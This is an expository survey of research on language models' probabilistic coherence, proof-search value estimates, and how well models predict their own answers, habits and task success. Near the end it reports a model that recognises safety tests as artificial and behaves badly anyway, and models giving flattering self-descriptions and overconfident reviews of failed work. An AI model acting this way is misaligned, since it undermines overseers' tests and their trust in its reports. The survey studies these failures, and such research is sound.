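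One can test coherence without knowing the answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models separately whether a label was correct and whether it was *not* correct, and checked whether the two probabilities added up to 100%. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 were medical research questions.

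Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, in two ways. When they used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a sum that was off from 100% by an average of 29 points. In 196 of 480 cases, "no" was the more probable answer for both. When the model stated its probabilities instead, the average error was 12 points. Because the two methods gave different results, no single number can be called the model's probability. Jev, a model trained to output probabilities for decisions, was off by 6 points, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. Li and colleagues mention another study in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly, so not all language models have this fault.

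In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for incoherence beyond negation. They asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of bets. One model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the next, and 81.67% to the two together, although the separate chances add up to 78.33%. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the least. It tended to grow when the questions had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in a question could increase it tenfold.

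Their results bear on whether incoherence does harm. The more coherent models were nearly always more accurate, but the models' average squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence went with a difference of less than 10% in accuracy. This small gap doesn't show that coherence hardly matters, because daily share returns are so hard to predict that even an ideal forecaster couldn't have done much better. The same test on mathematical statements, where a better reasoner can know much more, would be more informative.

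There is also reason to expect models trained on human writing to be incoherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers text by writers who disagree. Suppose half of them believe a conjecture and half reject it, and that believers write formally 70% of the time and the others 30%. A perfect predictor of this text gives the conjecture 70% in a formal context and 30% in an informal one. Both figures are correct predictions of what the writer will say, so more training text wouldn't change them. But if they are treated as the model's own opinion, a trader can buy a bet that pays $1 if the conjecture is true for 30 cents, sell it for 70 cents and keep 40 cents whether or not the conjecture is true.

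Dragonevskiy borrows the idea of limited traders from logical induction and allows each trader to combine only a few claims at a time. Checking a large set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and a bounded reasoner can realistically aim only to avoid losing to these limited traders. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, training against such traders reduced the profit available from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold. In half the runs, however, the model settled on uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training fixed this. At 7 billion parameters, the coherent model was also close to fully confident on most questions, and some of its coherence came from that, because giving 100% to a guess and 0% to its negation is coherent.

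People who want to rely on a model's probabilities have more reason to train it for coherence than people who want proofs from it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposal from the organisation LawZero for a safer system that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities, because otherwise its answer could depend on how someone divided up the question.

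### What a proof search estimates

In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof helped reach a silver-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It searches for proofs in Lean much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. After each step, Lean shows what remains to be proved, and a neural network suggests further steps and gives the position a value.

The meaning of the value depends on the reward. If the reward were 1 for a finished proof and 0 for a failure, the value would estimate the chance that the program finishes the proof within its budget. In AlphaProof, the reward is -1 for every step, so the value estimates how many steps remain. A position that certainly needs 10 more steps has the same value as one that is equally likely to need 2 or 18.

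Neither quantity is the probability that the statement is provable. A theorem whose shortest proof has a trillion steps is provable, but the right estimate of the program's chance of proving it is zero. The program's chances of proving a statement and of proving its negation also needn't add up to 100%. It might have a 2% chance of proving a conjecture and a 1% chance of refuting it, leaving a 97% chance that it does neither.

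This conjecture is twice as likely to be true as false only if the program is equally good at proving true conjectures and refuting false ones. If the program can refute 10% of the false conjectures of this type, a 1% chance of a refutation means that this one has a 10% chance of being false, so it is 90% likely to be true rather than 67%.

To guide its search, the program should estimate how likely it is to finish a proof from each position, because time spent on a true statement it cannot prove is wasted. Proof search is therefore good evidence for a narrow version of the representational claim, in which a reasoner needs graded estimates of where its own work will succeed. It is much weaker evidence that a reasoner needs probabilities for the truth of mathematical statements.

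### Whether the skill depends on hidden estimates

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures even though its forecasts were too high by a factor of six. This is strong evidence that a capable mathematician doesn't need calibrated *stated* probabilities, at least for its own chances of success.

Lean helps explain how this is possible, because a reliable check of the finished proof can replace a good estimate made beforehand. In Epoch's benchmark, the model keeps working until a proof passes the checker or it runs out of time or money. It never has to estimate how likely its proof is to be correct, just as the prime-hunting program never has to estimate the chance that a number is prime.

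But the test applies only to finished proofs. Over many hours of work, the model has to choose between approaches and drop the ones that aren't working, and the checker can't assess whether a partial idea is worth pursuing. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that may help with these choices. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model's position along this direction tracks its confidence in mathematics and programming tasks, even before it answers. The study also reports that moving the model along this direction changes its confidence. At the low end it questions itself and changes course more often, and at the high end it persists.

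This nearly meets the tampering test for the representational claim, since the quantity varies with success and affects what the model does next, but it doesn't show that the quantity is calibrated. To decide whether to continue, a model needs only a signal that is higher when things are going well and a threshold for giving up, so calibration may matter as little here as it does for alpha-beta search. It would matter more if the model had to weigh its chances against gains and losses that vary from problem to problem. Models did this badly in the exams that Fan and colleagues set.

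Epoch's extra attempts with Astra suggest how expensive poor allocation can be. They solved five of the Erdős problems and used over $220,000 of computing. The successful attempts cost less than $5,500, and nearly all the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved. The people running the experiment, not Astra, chose what to attempt. Nobody could have predicted every failure, but even a rough estimate of which problems were out of reach would have left far more money for the others.

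## Language models that predict their own behaviour

A language model has to predict its own behaviour to estimate whether it can solve a problem. Once the prompt and any random choices are fixed, the model's reply is a logical fact, but nobody has computed it before the model runs. An outside observer who has seen only the model's past replies also lacks empirical information about its parameters. The model can't read its parameters either, but it computes with them whenever it answers, so it might be able to predict its reply by carrying out part of the computation.

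### What counts as self-knowledge

A model can predict its own answer correctly without knowing anything about itself. To predict that it would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it only needs to know geography and that language models usually get such questions right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter criterion. It counts a fact as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model given the same training data and question does not.

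"I am GPT-4o" fails this test, because the model has probably read it in its training data or its prompt. In the first version of the paper, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) also discuss "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, another model could conclude the same thing from them. If it contained none, the model may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get.

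### Training a model to predict itself

The main experiment uses two models, M1 and M2. Suppose M1 continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask M1 what the second character of its answer would be, and the correct reply is "o". For other prompts, they ask whether M1 would give an even number or choose the option that makes more money. They ask about properties of the answer because M1 could predict the whole answer by responding to the original prompt.

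M1 trains on 30,000 questions of this kind. M2, a different model, trains on the same number and mix of questions about M1's behaviour. Both are then tested on six types of task that did not appear in training, and must answer without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. GPT-4o and Llama also predicted themselves better than they predicted each other. GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. GPT-4 had a similar advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

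Binder and colleagues considered several other explanations for M1's advantage. The advantage held in both directions, which is evidence against M2 being a weaker model. Lack of training does not seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The result also held when they selected prompts so that M1's answers were as varied after training as before, so it probably did not arise because training made M1's behaviour easier to predict.

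The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model is asked for an animal and says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task like this, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the gap for the second model was 21.3. The training data contained only the most likely answers, not their probabilities. Llama improved less on other properties, but GPT-4o improved on several of them.

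Binder and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's behaviour would change its self-predictions too. They took GPT-4o, which they had already trained to predict itself, and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. On new prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For questions about which of two ethical stances its answer would take, the figures were 76% and 24%. GPT-3.5 again gave weaker results.

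### Carrying out part of the computation

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 succeeds by simulating itself. A model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. Suppose M1 is asked what the second character would be if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would if M1 were continuing the sentence, and later layers might then pick out the "u". M1's good calibration would not require a separate estimate of confidence, because if M1 produces "cat" 60% of the time, its simulation would too.

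This would also explain why, even after training, the models couldn't do better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their answer. A model can produce a one-word answer in one or a few passes through its layers, but a film review takes hundreds. M1 can simulate almost none of a review before it must reply, much as Emmy, the agent who lives inside her own world, can't simulate herself in full before deciding.

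Self-prediction had no advantage on some shorter tasks either. When the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answer, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that M2 may do worse only because it had different training data or generalises differently. If so, a close relative of M1 should predict M1 about as well as M1 does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained several models to describe which inputs produce a given pattern in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. On activations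 from ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 out of 100, and Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same family and size, scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8 at best.

The objection is a good reason not to call this ability self-awareness, but the ability could still come from simulation. Simulation depends on having the right program to run, and a near-copy of M1 can carry out nearly the same computation, so it should be able to predict M1 in the same way.

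Later studies disagree about how far the advantage extends. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Both improved substantially, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. It reports that, without special training, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

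### Detecting one's own internal states

A model might also report on its activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by changing the activations of Claude models, adding a pattern that represents some concept. The models detected such changes with some accuracy.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows models monitoring their internal states. Every trial had either normal or altered activations, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four models with public weights often reported these as tampering, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt.

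They also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. In one of these experiments, the label indicated how strongly a model held to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B had predicted the right label, out of three, 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" got 57%.

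*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same idea to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that has just written a very strange sentence can infer that its temperature was high, but so can any other model that reads the sentence. The model has privileged access only if it judges its temperature more accurately than such a reader does.

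Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough to show that a system represents its own states. They point out that a program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold, without having any such representation. Binder's results don't require one either, and Lindsey reads them as evidence that models use their own learned concepts to predict themselves, without being explicitly aware of how they process text. But for judging whether a model can forecast its behaviour, accuracy matters more than whether the model represents its own states.

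### Predicting habits

People usually want to know how a model tends to behave, for example how often it gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of such tendencies on nine sets of behavioural tests. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in many different situations, such as giving in on questions from each academic subject, and compared these rates with the predictions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

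| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
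| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were mostly descriptions of AI systems in general, even though the models behaved very differently from one another on some of the tests. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour. But asking about "you" also produced more flattering answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description of the test predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

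Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's self-prediction training on four newer models. Accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, with smaller gains for Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This confirms that models can learn to predict their single answers, although it doesn't test whether they predict them better than an outsider could. The same training barely changed how well the models predicted their habits. For example, when Llama predicted its habits from a description, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

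Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that training can teach a model to report its next answer because the model computes that answer in a single pass, but that no single pass contains its average behaviour over hundreds of situations. If they are right, a model has to learn its habits from a record of its behaviour, as an outsider would. In their study, the outsider used this record slightly better than the model did.

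Another problem is that training on such a record changes the behaviour the model is learning to predict. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, but Llama's changed enough that its new self-description partly fitted its behaviour before training. An accurate prediction has to fit the agent that results from making it, as with Garrabrant's algorithms that predict their own choices. The researchers could retrain the model on its new behaviour, but they would have to measure repeatedly to find out whether its self-description and behaviour converge.

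### Forecasting success on a task

Predicting whether one will succeed is harder than predicting one's answer, because it also requires predicting whether the answer would be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

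In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in turn, and they saw the results of the jobs they accepted. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents a job. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose.

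Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did, so it chose jobs more sensibly but still stated probabilities that were too high. If jobs forecast at 75% succeed half the time, an agent that accepts only jobs it forecasts above 75% makes the same choices as a calibrated agent that accepts only jobs above 50%. Sonnet still needed some ability to rank the jobs, because declining half of them at random would have earned nothing.

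The information an agent gains while working through a longer task doesn't reliably improve its forecasts of success. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast whether they would succeed after every step of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at recognising their successes after finishing than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

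*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points and reviewed the result after the work was finished.

| Model | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After review | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
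| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. It rose again when the reviewers saw a plausible finished solution. For all three models, forecasts made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than these reviews did, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Gemini's initial forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

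*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a forecast made during a task should estimate the chance of eventual success, because many different steps can lead to a solution and it often makes no sense to ask whether one step is correct. It also warns that a score pooled over many tasks can reflect things other than foresight, such as differences in difficulty. An agent that only recognises hard tasks will rank tasks by its chance of success fairly well, but so would an outsider who knows nothing about that agent.

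### The argument that models are self-predictors

According to one argument, self-prediction is much more central to language models than these experiments suggest, because modelling other minds can require modelling oneself. For example, a chess player who has just blundered may make the next move quickly and casually so that the opponent won't suspect anything, which requires thinking about how the opponent sees them. Companies train language models to meet users' expectations, including expectations about the model, so the models should come under pressure to represent themselves.

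On this view, a language model needs no goals beyond prediction. It outputs its prediction of what text fits the situation, and when that output controls tools, the prediction becomes an action. An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it, such as "I will pick up the glass". A goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. An accurate predictor of this kind should learn to anticipate its own actions.

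A language model trivially predicts its own next token. The program draws each token from the model's own probabilities, so they are perfectly calibrated forecasts of what it will write next, however foolish the text is. The experiments test predictions that don't make themselves true. Binder and colleagues asked in one conversation what M1 would do in another, and a model that expects to fix a bug may still fail. On such questions, ordinary training left models about as accurate as a simple guess, or with a picture of AI systems in general. If there is pressure on models to represent themselves accurately, it has had little visible effect so far.

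Supporters of the argument also point to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognises that a safety test is artificial and behaves badly anyway. How often it does so depends on whether it takes the test to be a puzzle, a simulation or a trap, and supporters think this is because the model is predicting what fits the scene. But a model whose goal is to do what its testers seem to want would behave the same way. The change in Llama's behaviour after training on its own record fits the argument somewhat better, because it suggests that what a model learns about itself can affect what it does. This is also weak evidence, though, since almost any training can change a model's behaviour.

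### What a calibrated forecast would be good for

An agent that knew its chances of success could ask for help when they were low. Suppose a company accepts any code that the reviewing model rates at 70% or more and sends the rest to a person. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, about 72% of the failed solutions got such a rating, so the company would have accepted most of the failures without a person checking them. When the reviewer was instructed to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%.

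Correcting the ratings afterwards is not enough, because a standard correction doesn't change their order. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a correction fitted to past results brought the calibration error of the ordinary reviews down to 1 point, but a randomly chosen success still had only a 58% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen failure. From the corrected forecasts, the company would learn that about a third of the solutions work, but not much about which ones.

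When a model decides which tasks to decline, a good ranking can be enough even if its probabilities are wrong, as in the study of open conjectures by Khaitan and colleagues. Honest reports about behaviour also need accurate probabilities. A user who asks whether a model would misuse a tool wants to know how often this model would do it. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that an answer such as "I would not" shouldn't reassure anyone. They suggest asking the model what a capable AI agent would do in that situation, since this is about as informative and less biased. This is useful advice, but the answer won't reveal a fault peculiar to that model, which is the most important thing for a safety test to find.

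It isn't clear that more capable models forecast themselves better. In Binder's experiments, GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had almost no advantage in predicting itself. But Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were more accurate forecasters only in the Claude family. Blandfort and Pawar compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with smaller models on four of their tests. The correlation for the larger models' self-descriptions was only 0.02 higher, and the margin of error allowed for a modest improvement or decline.

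The latest models don't all err in the same direction either. *rTaste* (2026) had research agents design experiments and forecast the results. GPT-6 Astra and three other models from OpenAI and Meta gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The forecasts weren't directly about the agents' own abilities, but the agents had designed the experiments and read more than anyone judging them from a short description. Their forecasts were still no more accurate, within the margin of error, than those of a model that saw only the original paper and the descriptions.
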